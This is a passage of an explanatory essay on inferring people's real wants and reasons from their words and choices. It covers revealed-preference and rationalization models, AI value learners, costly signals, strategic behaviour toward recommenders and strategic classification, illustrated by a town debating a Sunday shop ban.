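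Limits on each person's influence seem more promising, because they don't require anyone to judge sincerity. The Habermas Machine already caps opinions at 200 words, which helps if longer arguments mislead models more. In later work, Fish and colleagues aim for summaries in which any share of the participants controls roughly the same share of the words. One exaggerator among 100 people would then control about 1% of the text, however passionately they wrote. Tessler and colleagues also mention ways of combining rankings that are less sensitive to outliers, though these could also reduce the influence of sincere people with unusual views.

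Another way to limit influence is to divide a large group into small ones. Tessler and colleagues describe 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables. The system finds common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. A prompt injection would at first reach only one table, and people could inspect the statements at every stage. But each person has more power over a small table than over a large meeting. If everyone else is equally likely to prefer either of two drafts, one person at a table of five decides the result 37.5% of the time, compared with about 8% in a single meeting of 101.

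The town's 25 believers could use that power together. If the officials randomly seated 100 residents at 20 tables of five, about 15 of the tables would have at least one believer. Each believer could give Ruth's reason in their own words, within the word limit and under their own name.

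## Inferring wants and reasons from choices

A *value learner*, an AI system that infers what people value, can use their choices as well as what they write about their motives. Choices are harder to fake than reasons, because someone who picks an option they don't want may end up with it.

Economists infer what people want from their choices using the principle of *revealed preference*, which holds that someone who picks one option when another was available prefers the first. This requires choices to be consistent. If Sam picks an option from a long menu, he must still pick it when other options are removed, and then a single ranking explains all his choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, warn that even such a ranking may not be what the person wants. A recruiter who always takes the top file from an alphabetical pile seems to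 prefer candidate A to candidate B, even though the choice depends only on the order of the files. Someone could even consistently choose whatever makes them least happy.

Computer scientists use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer what people want from their behaviour over many steps. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number, and the method searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Some versions assume that people always choose the best action. Others assume that people are *noisily rational*, so the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e<sup>v</sup>*, where *v* is its value to the person. If closing the shops is worth one unit more to Sam than opening them, he closes them 73% of the time. If it is worth three units more, he closes them 95% of the time.

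Both methods assume that people at least roughly pursue what they want. But people sometimes give up what they want because they can't defend it, and economists have modeled this.

### People who choose only what they can justify

Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, describe a woman called Dee who would rather see a movie than work, and would rather work than visit a relative in hospital. Offered work or the movie, she picks the movie. When the hospital visit is also possible, she picks work. She can tell herself that her work is pressing, which puts work first, or that it isn't, which puts the visit first, the movie second and work last. Without the visit, the second story justifies the movie. With all three options, neither story puts the movie first, so she chooses work over the visit.

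In the model, a *rationale* is a story that a person accepts about which options are better than others. The person can justify an option if at least one rationale ranks it above everything else on the menu. They pick their favourite among the options they can justify. Adding options to a menu therefore never makes an existing option easier to justify. Dee could justify work on the long menu, since she picked it, so she could also have justified it on the short one. She picked the movie there instead, so she must prefer the movie to work.

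Ridout (2021), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, requires more of a rationale. It must be a complete ranking of the options, and the person must think it would be acceptable to act on that ranking. The person's own ranking might not be one they consider acceptable.

Suppose the town lets Sam decide what happens on Sundays. He can close the shops and keep the day quiet, close the shops and hold a children's fair in the square, or leave the shops open and guarantee every worker their choice of weekday off. He feels he can defend a decision only if it puts either workers or children first.

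| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Sam wants | Quiet Sunday | Fair | Weekday off |
| Putting workers first | Weekday off | Quiet Sunday | Fair |
| Putting children first | Fair | Weekday off | Quiet Sunday |

If the only options are the quiet Sunday and the weekday off, both acceptable rankings favour the weekday off, so Sam picks that. The officials might conclude that he cares more about workers than about closing the shops. When they add the fair, he picks it, because he can now say he is closing the shops for the children's sake. But if they offer him only the fair and the quiet Sunday, he picks the quiet Sunday, so he didn't choose the fair out of a liking for fairs. He chose it because it gave him an excuse to close the shops, which is what he wanted.

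### What the choices identify

Sam's choices between pairs of options form a cycle. He picks the quiet Sunday over the fair, the fair over the weekday off, and the weekday off over the quiet Sunday. Under Cherepanov and colleagues' model, these choices prove only that he prefers the quiet Sunday to the fair. He might like the weekday off best but be unable to justify depriving the children of the fair.

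Cherepanov and colleagues would resolve this with an assumption about what he can justify. If he can defend choosing the weekday off over the fair, then his choice of the fair shows that he prefers it. His speeches about tired shop workers would support that assumption. Even an insincere reason can therefore help a value learner by showing which excuses are available to the speaker.

Ridout's model gives the same answer without the assumption. Suppose Sam preferred the weekday off to the fair. He picked the fair from that pair, so every acceptable ranking must put the fair above the weekday off. He also picked the quiet Sunday over the fair, so at least one acceptable ranking puts the quiet Sunday above the fair, and therefore above the weekday off. With all three options available, he could have justified the quiet Sunday and would have picked it. He picked the fair instead, so he must prefer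 the fair to the weekday off. The argument fails in Cherepanov and colleagues' model because their rationales needn't rank every option.

Because Ridout's model is more precise, it can't explain some choices that Cherepanov and colleagues' model can. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two in the shop and bought neither, though he would have bought either one if it had been the only one there. Under Cherepanov and colleagues' model, he may have been unable to justify picking one over the other. Ridout's model rules this out because an acceptable ranking that puts an encyclopedia above buying nothing must put one of the two encyclopedias first, so he could have justified buying that one.

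Neither model detects people whose excuse justifies every choice they make. Ridout's rule is to assume that people want what they choose unless their choices conflict. If Sam only chooses between a ban and no ban, concern for workers justifies the ban every time and his choices never conflict. The officials would have to offer him an option that helps workers without giving him what he wants, such as the weekday off.

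Adding options can also take an excuse away. In one of Ridout's examples, a person can take a 50% chance of $10, give a charity $6 for certain, or give it a 25% chance of $24. If only one of the donations is offered, a selfish person can turn down the certain one by claiming to enjoy risk, or the risky one by claiming to be cautious. If both are offered, neither claim justifies taking the chance of $10.

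### An experiment with two films

*A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) describes an experiment by Snyder and colleagues (1979) that varied people's excuses in this way. Participants chose between two rooms with film projectors, one empty and one with a person in a wheelchair. If both rooms were showing the same film, participants typically joined the other person. If the films were different, they typically chose the empty room.

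The usual interpretation is that many participants wanted to avoid the disabled person but did so only when they could claim to prefer the other film. The experimenters designed the study so that a general preference for one film couldn't explain the result. The claimed taste in films plays the same role here as concern for children does in Sam's case.

But these were the typical choices of a group, and Ridout points out that ordinary differences in taste could also produce them. Suppose 40% of participants always choose the empty room, and do so openly. The other 60% slightly prefer company but care more about the film. If both rooms show the same film, 60% join the stranger. If the films differ and tastes are evenly split, half of the 60% find their favourite film in the empty room, so 70% of all participants sit alone. The majority has switched rooms even though nobody needed an excuse.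 The experiment is suggestive evidence of a hidden motive, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Why Ridout compares different people

Researchers could avoid this problem by having each participant make all the choices. But people who want to hide a prejudice may notice that their choices together would reveal it, and choose consistently to conceal it. Ridout therefore proposes asking each person for one choice and comparing groups given slightly different menus.

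In the example, people can do nothing, volunteer for a difficult and very important task, or volunteer for an easy and somewhat important one. A second group has the same options, except that anyone who volunteers for the difficult task has a small chance of getting the easy one instead. If people chose what they liked best, the same share of each group should pick the easy task, because someone who prefers the easy task to the difficult one also prefers it to a gamble between the two.

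Some people would rather do nothing but feel they can't refuse the difficult task because it is so important, so they take the easy one as a compromise. In the second group, the difficult task is slightly less important, and a few of these people may feel able to refuse both. If 30% of the first group and 22% of the second pick the easy task, at least 8% of people could not justify doing nothing when given the first group's options.

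Policymakers could use this method to estimate how common hidden motives are. It is much less useful to officials who have to decide whose vote to discount, because it doesn't identify the people in the 8%.

### Enough rationales can explain anything

These models can identify hidden wants because they limit how much a rationale can explain. Without such limits, a researcher could use a different ranking to explain each choice, and *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) shows that *N* − 1 rankings would then be enough to explain any pattern of choices from menus drawn from *N* options.

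To see why, let *b* be the person's choice from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If the person picks something other than *b* from some menu, that option's ranking explains the choice. If they pick *b* from a shorter menu, at least one option is missing, and the missing option's ranking puts *b* above everything that remains. With ten options, nine rankings can explain any behaviour. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. A long list of motives that fits everything Sam has done is therefore no evidence that he has those motives.

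Cherepanov and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that one fixed preference guides the choice between rationales. Their model rules out, for example, picking *x* over *y* from a pair, then *y* from a longer menu, then *x* again from a still longer one. But it fits any pattern of choices among three options, so testing it requires at least four. Choices among three options can contradict Ridout's model, as Schelling's trip to the bookshop shows.

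A new option can also change a choice without supplying an excuse. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner who picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. The diner may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook a good steak. Similarly, Sam might take the weekday off as a sign that the council has money to spend, and so become more optimistic about the fair. A value learner can't tell from his choices alone whether the new option gave him an excuse or information.

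### Separating wants from mistakes

People's mistakes create a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function *R*, for what they want, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour, biases included. A value learner observes only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, so even a perfect record of Sam's actions is compatible with every account of what he wants.

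| What Sam wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Closed shops, among other things | Fairly well, with ordinary human biases |
| Nothing at all | By following a fixed list of actions |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| The opposite of everything in the first row | By reliably doing what serves him worst |

The mistake could have serious consequences. Without assumptions about the planner, anything an AI system does on Sam's behalf could fall short of what he wants by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

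Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring the simplest one doesn't help. Every explanation has to generate Sam's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The explanations in the second and third rows of the table need only that program and a few extra instructions, so they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible explanation also has to specify every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this makes the sensible explanation considerably longer.

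One reply is that the sensible explanation could also be the simplest. If Sam's brain works by pursuing wants with limited skill, then a description of those wants and limits may be the shortest program for his behaviour. The explanations in the second and third rows would have to include that program, making them slightly longer. The number of human biases doesn't refute this, because human behaviour is complicated too. The original argument may also rule out too much. A law that simply lists every event could "explain" the universe, yet physicists still expect simplicity to lead them to better laws.

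The comparison with physics offers limited reassurance, because physicists have good reason to think that simple laws govern the world, but a brain may not have separate parts for wants and for planning. The reply also doesn't rule out the last row of the table, since reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a short instruction. If that instruction adds five bits to the program, a standard preference for simplicity favours the sensible version by only 32 to 1, which is worrying when the system might do the opposite of what someone wants.

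Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A value learner would need similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative*. Noisy rationality is one example, but it treats errors as random, so a value learner using it can mistake a repeated error for a want.

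In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make the more realistic assumption that people are still learning to get what they want. They assume either that a person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that the person gradually becomes noisily rational. They prove that a value learner can recover what the person wants in some of these settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

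In the town, the choice of assumptions could bring back the justification filter in another form. If the designers of a value learner treat religious belief as a mistake, the system might conclude that Sam doesn't really want the shops closed, much as Harsanyi replaced manifest preferences with true ones. It would discount his want without asking for his reasons, and he might never find out why.

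### A want that says nothing about its reason

Suppose a value learner overcomes these problems and correctly infers that Sam ranks the quiet Sunday first, the fair second and the weekday off third. Sam's ranking comes from doctrine, but Petra may have the same ranking because Sunday is the only day her whole family is at home and a noisy fair would wake the baby. Sam and Petra would make identical choices among these options.

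Offering more options would reveal differences between some people. Petra might accept a quiet Monday if everyone in her family had Mondays off, while Sam would not. But his refusal wouldn't prove that he has a doctrine, since people can also want quiet Sundays for their own sake. Even if the officials learned exactly which Sundays Sam would like, they still wouldn't know whether his reason is acceptable.

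Evidence that Sam is hiding a want doesn't show that the want is morally objectionable. Ridout notes that legal or social pressure may also prevent people from acting openly on morally unobjectionable preferences. Sam might want quiet for a sick relative who has asked him not to mention the illness.

This matters much less for an AI assistant that only has to serve Sam, because it can arrange quiet Sundays for him without knowing why he likes them. A filter, however, needs a connection between the want and a value it can judge, and value-learning methods rarely provide one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards learned from human feedback are generally not explicitly linked to specific human values.

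### Using words and choices together

Much recent work therefore combines choices with what people say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. In the study, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 saw a person's choices and correctly predicted 74% of their later ones. Another copy saw the instructions and correctly predicted 71%. With only two choices, the model predicted as accurately as it did with the instructions.

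People seem to find it hard to write good instructions, since instructions written by an AI predicted about as well as the choices did. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. Participants did no better than chance at picking the more accurate agent to act for them. They had an incentive to be clear and honest because the agents' choices could determine their pay, whereas Sam would have an incentive to mislead.

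Reasons are most useful when choices are ambiguous. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. If the person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the robot may learn to choose red boxes. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the feature that matters. The paper's method splits the value of each option into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, and trains the system to explain the person's preference mainly by the first part. The method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as others when colours and sizes no longer went together.

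The method relies on the stated reason being true. If Sam said he wanted the ban for the sake of shop workers, the method would infer that he cares about their rest. It might then recommend the weekday off over the quiet Sunday he wants, so his false reason would backfire, as it could with the Habermas Machine.

Choices can also clarify what someone's words mean. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets a robot told to "Stay away" infer from the path its user demonstrated that the user meant the laptop. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

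In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) usually give priority to what people say when it conflicts with what they choose. The study used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. If someone supports a policy that the system associates with saving money but mentions only cooperation, one of the methods assumes that saving money isn't why that person supports the policy.

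Two evaluators read a sample of the participants' choices and explanations and judged which values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. On those 122, a method that combined choices with explanations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as one that used choices alone. But explanations alone did almost as well as the combination, and the evaluators had read the same explanations, so the study can't show whether those explanations were true. Sam could exploit a system that favors explanations over choices whenever the two conflict.

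Ellis and Huang found that Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow written instructions when those instructions and a person's past choices favored different lotteries. Two value learners could therefore reach different conclusions about Sam from the same evidence.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) suggests judging people's reports by their intended use. It compares people's stated priorities with what they reward in AI responses. The reasons people reported matched the qualities they perceived in a response, but their stated priorities were, on average, almost unrelated to the weight they gave the concrete text features chosen to represent those priorities. A stated reason can therefore describe accurately what someone noticed but predict poorly what they will choose.

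A filter would be safer if officials treated each stated reason as a prediction and tested it. Suppose all 60 supporters of the Sunday ban say they want it for the sake of shop workers, which is true of 35 and false of the other 25, who are believers. The officials offer each supporter a choice between the ban and a guaranteed weekday off for shop workers, and promise to carry out the choice of one person picked at random. If 28 of the 35 and 3 of the 25 choose the weekday off, then about 90% of those who choose it were telling the truth. Of the 29 who choose the ban, 22 are believers.

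If the officials counted only the 31 who passed, the ban would fail by 31 to 40, as it would have if everyone had reported honestly. But they would ignore seven people who really care about shop workers and thought a common day of rest would help those workers more. The test also works only while the supporters don't know how the officials will use their choices.

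## How behaviour changes once it counts as evidence

Once supporters of the ban know how the officials will use their choices, Sam can pick the weekday off just to look like Ruth. Gibbard's theorem covers acts as well as words. The argument for relying on behaviour is that Sam can write about tired shop workers without giving anything up, but acting as if he cares about them takes time or money each time. Sincere people also spend time or money on their acts, though, so the officials can't tell who is pretending from that alone.

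### What a costly act can prove

Suppose the officials count a supporter only if that person has volunteered at an advice centre for shop workers. An hour there costs Ruth the equivalent of $5, because she gives up free time but finds the work worthwhile. It costs Sam $15. As before, each has a 10% chance of deciding a result worth $1,000 to them, so having their vote counted is worth $100. If the officials require *h* hours, Ruth will volunteer and Sam won't when

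5*h* ≤ 100 < 15*h*.

Any whole number of hours from 7 to 20 works. At ten hours, Ruth pays $50 to gain $100, while Sam would have to pay $150.

Economists call such an act a *costly signal*. In models that follow Michael Spence's 1973 work, signals can separate people completely under a *single-crossing condition*, which here means that each extra hour must be less of a burden for a sincere person than for a pretender. If an hour were equally burdensome for Ruth and Sam, no requirement would separate them.

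People's costs also differ for reasons unrelated to their motives. Petra cares about shop workers too, but she has a baby at home, so an hour away costs her $20. A retired believer has free afternoons, so an hour costs him only $4. Petra will do at most five hours and the retired believer will do 25, so he would meet any requirement that she would. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes earlier work that calls this effect "muddling".

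The signal also has to be larger when more is at stake. If the $1,000 covers one year and the ban will last ten, Sam's counted vote is worth $1,000 and he will do ten hours to get it. The officials would have to require at least 67 hours to stop him, which would cost Ruth $335. As with the fines for lying, six believers who act together each gain the full $1,000, even if the ban lasts only a year, so each will do up to 66 hours. Ruth, acting alone, gives up after 20, so any requirement high enough to stop the group would also exclude her.

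A value learner's evidence often consists of acts that cost much less, such as clicks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists clicks alongside rankings and approvals as signals that learned ranking systems combine, much as an election combines votes. Suppose a click on an article about shop workers costs Sam a fifth of a cent in lost time and Ruth half that, because she wants to read it. With $100 at stake, the learner would have to require more than 50,000 clicks to deter Sam, and he could write a program to do the clicking.

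### People who adjust to a recommender

Recommenders pick songs or videos for people based on their past behaviour, which gives users a reason to act strategically. Suppose someone would get one point of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects a click to fill the next ten places with cat videos, each worth 0.3 points less to them than what a varied selection would put there. Clicking would gain them one point now and lose them three later, so they scroll past, and the system may treat this as evidence that they don't like cat videos.

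Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online, 657 of whom remained in the analysis. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no new information. Separately, half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the general population's tastes. The player actually chose every song at random, so any differences in behaviour between the groups couldn't have come from the system learning to play them different music.

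Participants who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. Participants who thought listening time mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

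Participants may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect, because people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than the uninformed group, even though their instructions never mentioned likes. But the information had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. If people were adapting only for their own benefit, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Some may have been trying to help the system learn.

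In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering the apps they normally use, although this figure is an average of ten ChatGPT classifications that varied widely. One participant wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others used private browsing or second accounts to keep some activity off their record. Many of these people misreported a single reaction to give the system a more accurate picture of their overall tastes, whereas Sam has more at stake and wants to mislead. The experiment shows that people will adapt their behaviour for very small rewards, but it doesn't show how far they would go to mislead.

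People will give up money to influence what an AI system learns. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. Participants who thought their answers would train an AI system rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than a control group did. In a second experiment, they rejected these offers just as often when only other people would play against that system.

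Participants gave up very little, since the bonus was 5% of one randomly chosen round and rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, so feeling watched may explain part of the difference. Still, a value learner would normally treat giving up money as good evidence of what someone wants, but here it partly showed what people wanted the system to learn.

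Keeping the criteria secret doesn't stop people from changing their behaviour, because they guess what the criteria are. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, who described themselves as more analytical when they expected AI to assess them. In a pilot study, 278 freelancers applied for one of two jobs that differed only in whether AI or a human would assess them. On a scale from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), they rated themselves 4.41 on average for the AI assessor and 4.02 for the human one. The studies mostly measured how people described themselves, not how they acted, but they show that people adapt to a rule nobody has told them, possibly in a way that doesn't help them.

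A system that keeps learning can also make a temporary change last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a platform ran a campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. Similarly, if the believers read about shop workers for a month before the vote, a value learner might keep treating the believers as the workers' friends for years.

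### Rules that allow for adaptation

*Strategic classification* is the study of rules for sorting people who will change their behaviour in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" can then change their visible features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant facing rejection will change if some accepted *y* has a cost below 2. The Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original features.

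Suppose the officials want to count only supporters who had volunteered for at least ten hours before volunteering counted as evidence. An extra hour now costs everyone $15 and being counted is worth $100, so people will add up to six hours to qualify. If the officials require 16 hours, everyone who started with ten or more will qualify. Someone who started with nine would need seven more, at a cost of $105, and will give up. The rule identifies the right people, but someone who started with exactly ten hours has to spend $90 to qualify.

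Hardt and colleagues' main result covers *separable* costs, which have the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *c*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)).

Suppose the cost of changing behaviour is an amount that depends only on where the person ends up, minus an amount that depends only on where they started. An efficient algorithm can then learn a rule from examples that is almost as accurate as any rule could be once people adapt. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes finding the best one as computationally intractable.

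But even the best possible rule may work badly. If people can make any change without effort, anyone can copy whatever the Jury accepts, so the Jury can only accept everybody or reject everybody. The officials had this problem with Ruth's and Sam's stated reasons, and a filter based on clicks has nearly the same problem.

Björkegren and colleagues tested a related approach with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to judge who will repay a loan. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the researchers first paid them to change one habit at a time. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. The estimates imply that the same payment would change the number of texts about 17 times as much as the number of outgoing calls.

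The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The formula rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts, but people who didn't know the formula tended to do the opposite, though their responses varied a lot. Across three such guessing tasks, revealing a standard formula increased its average error by 23%. The researchers also designed a formula that gave less weight to habits that are easy to fake. When they revealed this formula, its error was only 8% higher than the standard formula's error when kept secret.

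None of the formulas predicted income well, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in it. The study also found muddling, because some people were better than others at faking their habits. People at the 90th percentile of skill found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. If everyone had been equally skilled, their behaviour would have shifted by the same amount and the formula could have corrected for the shift.

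### Gaming and improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the decision-maker tries to see through any change people make in response to a rule, but some changes are worth encouraging. In their example, a school favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents could respond by filling an attic with books nobody reads. A child who studies harder for an entrance exam is also responding to a rule, but learns something. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines a response as *gaming* if it changes the prediction without changing the quality the rule is meant to predict, and as *improvement* if it makes that quality better.

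To encourage improvement, the designer has to know what causes what. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites a proof that the designer can't avoid this problem. The officials would need to find out whether time at the advice centre makes people care about shop workers, or whether people who already care choose to go. The difficulty of faking and improving also matters. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), some people choose a fake that might fail over an improvement that would certainly get them accepted, because the fake is easier.

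Some current work tries to discourage gaming by leaving people unsure which rule they face. Suppose Sam can fake either an interest in volunteering or a record of signing workers' petitions, at $60 each, and being counted is still worth $100. If the officials announce which one they will check, he will fake it. If they will toss a coin to decide, faking one gives him a 50% chance of being counted, worth $50, and faking both costs $120, so he fakes nothing. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best random mixture of rules is at least as accurate as the best single rule, and sometimes more accurate.

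In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the designer announces several possible rules without saying which one applies. On an illustrative data set, a rule that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate. A single published rule designed to account for gaming was 88.4% accurate, and accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. Real people may respond differently, since *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites evidence that they depart substantially from the rational behaviour such models usually assume. Björkegren and colleagues also object that randomizing defeats a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how others are judging them.

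### Evidence from before the filter

The officials could instead look at what people did before anyone had a reason to pretend, as with Ruth's old letter to the newspaper. They could also watch people without their knowledge. If Sam has never used an unstaffed vending machine on a Sunday, concern for shop workers doesn't explain why. Such evidence is hard to manipulate, though most acts fit several motives.

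Covert evidence works only until people find out about it. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a secret rule can leak, and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Once Sam and other residents suspect that the town reads their payment records, they can pay in cash.

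Officials could keep updating a secret rule as people learn to get round it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case chosen to show how standard methods can fail. The original rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to nearly 4,000 once people adapted. Three updates reduced it to 4.4, but it took about a thousand to get close to 1.9, which a rule designed to account for adaptation achieved without any updates.

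Covert evidence also raises a problem of consent. The Kenyan participants knew what the app recorded and could refuse to install it, but the researchers sometimes kept the formula secret, so people can agree to share data without knowing exactly how a rule will use it. However, those participants were agreeing to a chance of winning money, while the town would be asking people for evidence it could use to discount their votes.

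If the officials ask permission, Sam will refuse, and they will be tempted to treat his refusal as a sign of doctrine. Nora, who would refuse just because she doesn't want her neighbours reading her bank statements, would then lose her vote too, and agreeing would no longer be a free choice. If they don't ask, they will be secretly monitoring religious observance in order to discount believers' votes, which seems worse than the lies they wanted to catch. Public acts are less of a problem, such as Ruth's letter, which she meant people to read. But if anything a person does may later count against them, Sam might stop going to services.

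The law also increasingly limits secrecy. The European Union's data protection rules require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Goergen and colleagues list laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City that require organisations to say when they use AI to assess people.

### When Sam comes to mean it

Suppose Sam volunteers at the advice centre only to qualify. He meets shop assistants who haven't had a free day in weeks, and he starts to care about them. The reason he gave to get the ban is now true. If the filter is meant to detect concern for workers, his response began as gaming and became improvement.

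If the officials want the ban to rest on reasons they can defend, Sam's change is a success, provided his new reason would be enough without his doctrine. If six believers changed this way, the ban would pass just as it does with six liars, but everyone counted in favour would hold the reason they gave.

However, if the officials want to find out what residents value, the filter has changed the values it was supposed to measure. A town that accepted only religious reasons might have sent Ruth to church to qualify, and she might have come out a believer. Officials in either town could then point to the converts as proof that they had chosen the right reasons. The danger is greater with a value learner that rewards certain motives for years and then treats their spread as a discovery about what people want. To avoid this mistake, the learner would need a record of people's values from before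 it began, or a comparison group it had not influenced.

Sam's concern is real even though it began as a pretence, but the officials can't be sure how deeply he holds it while it still earns him a vote. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five more studies using the ultimatum game. According to WashU, the researchers' university, participants who had been training an AI system kept rejecting unfair offers after they learned that their choices no longer trained it. They may have done so out of habit rather than conviction. The officials could run a similar test by announcing that volunteering no longer counts and seeing whether Sam still turns up at the advice centre, though this would work only if he believed the announcement.
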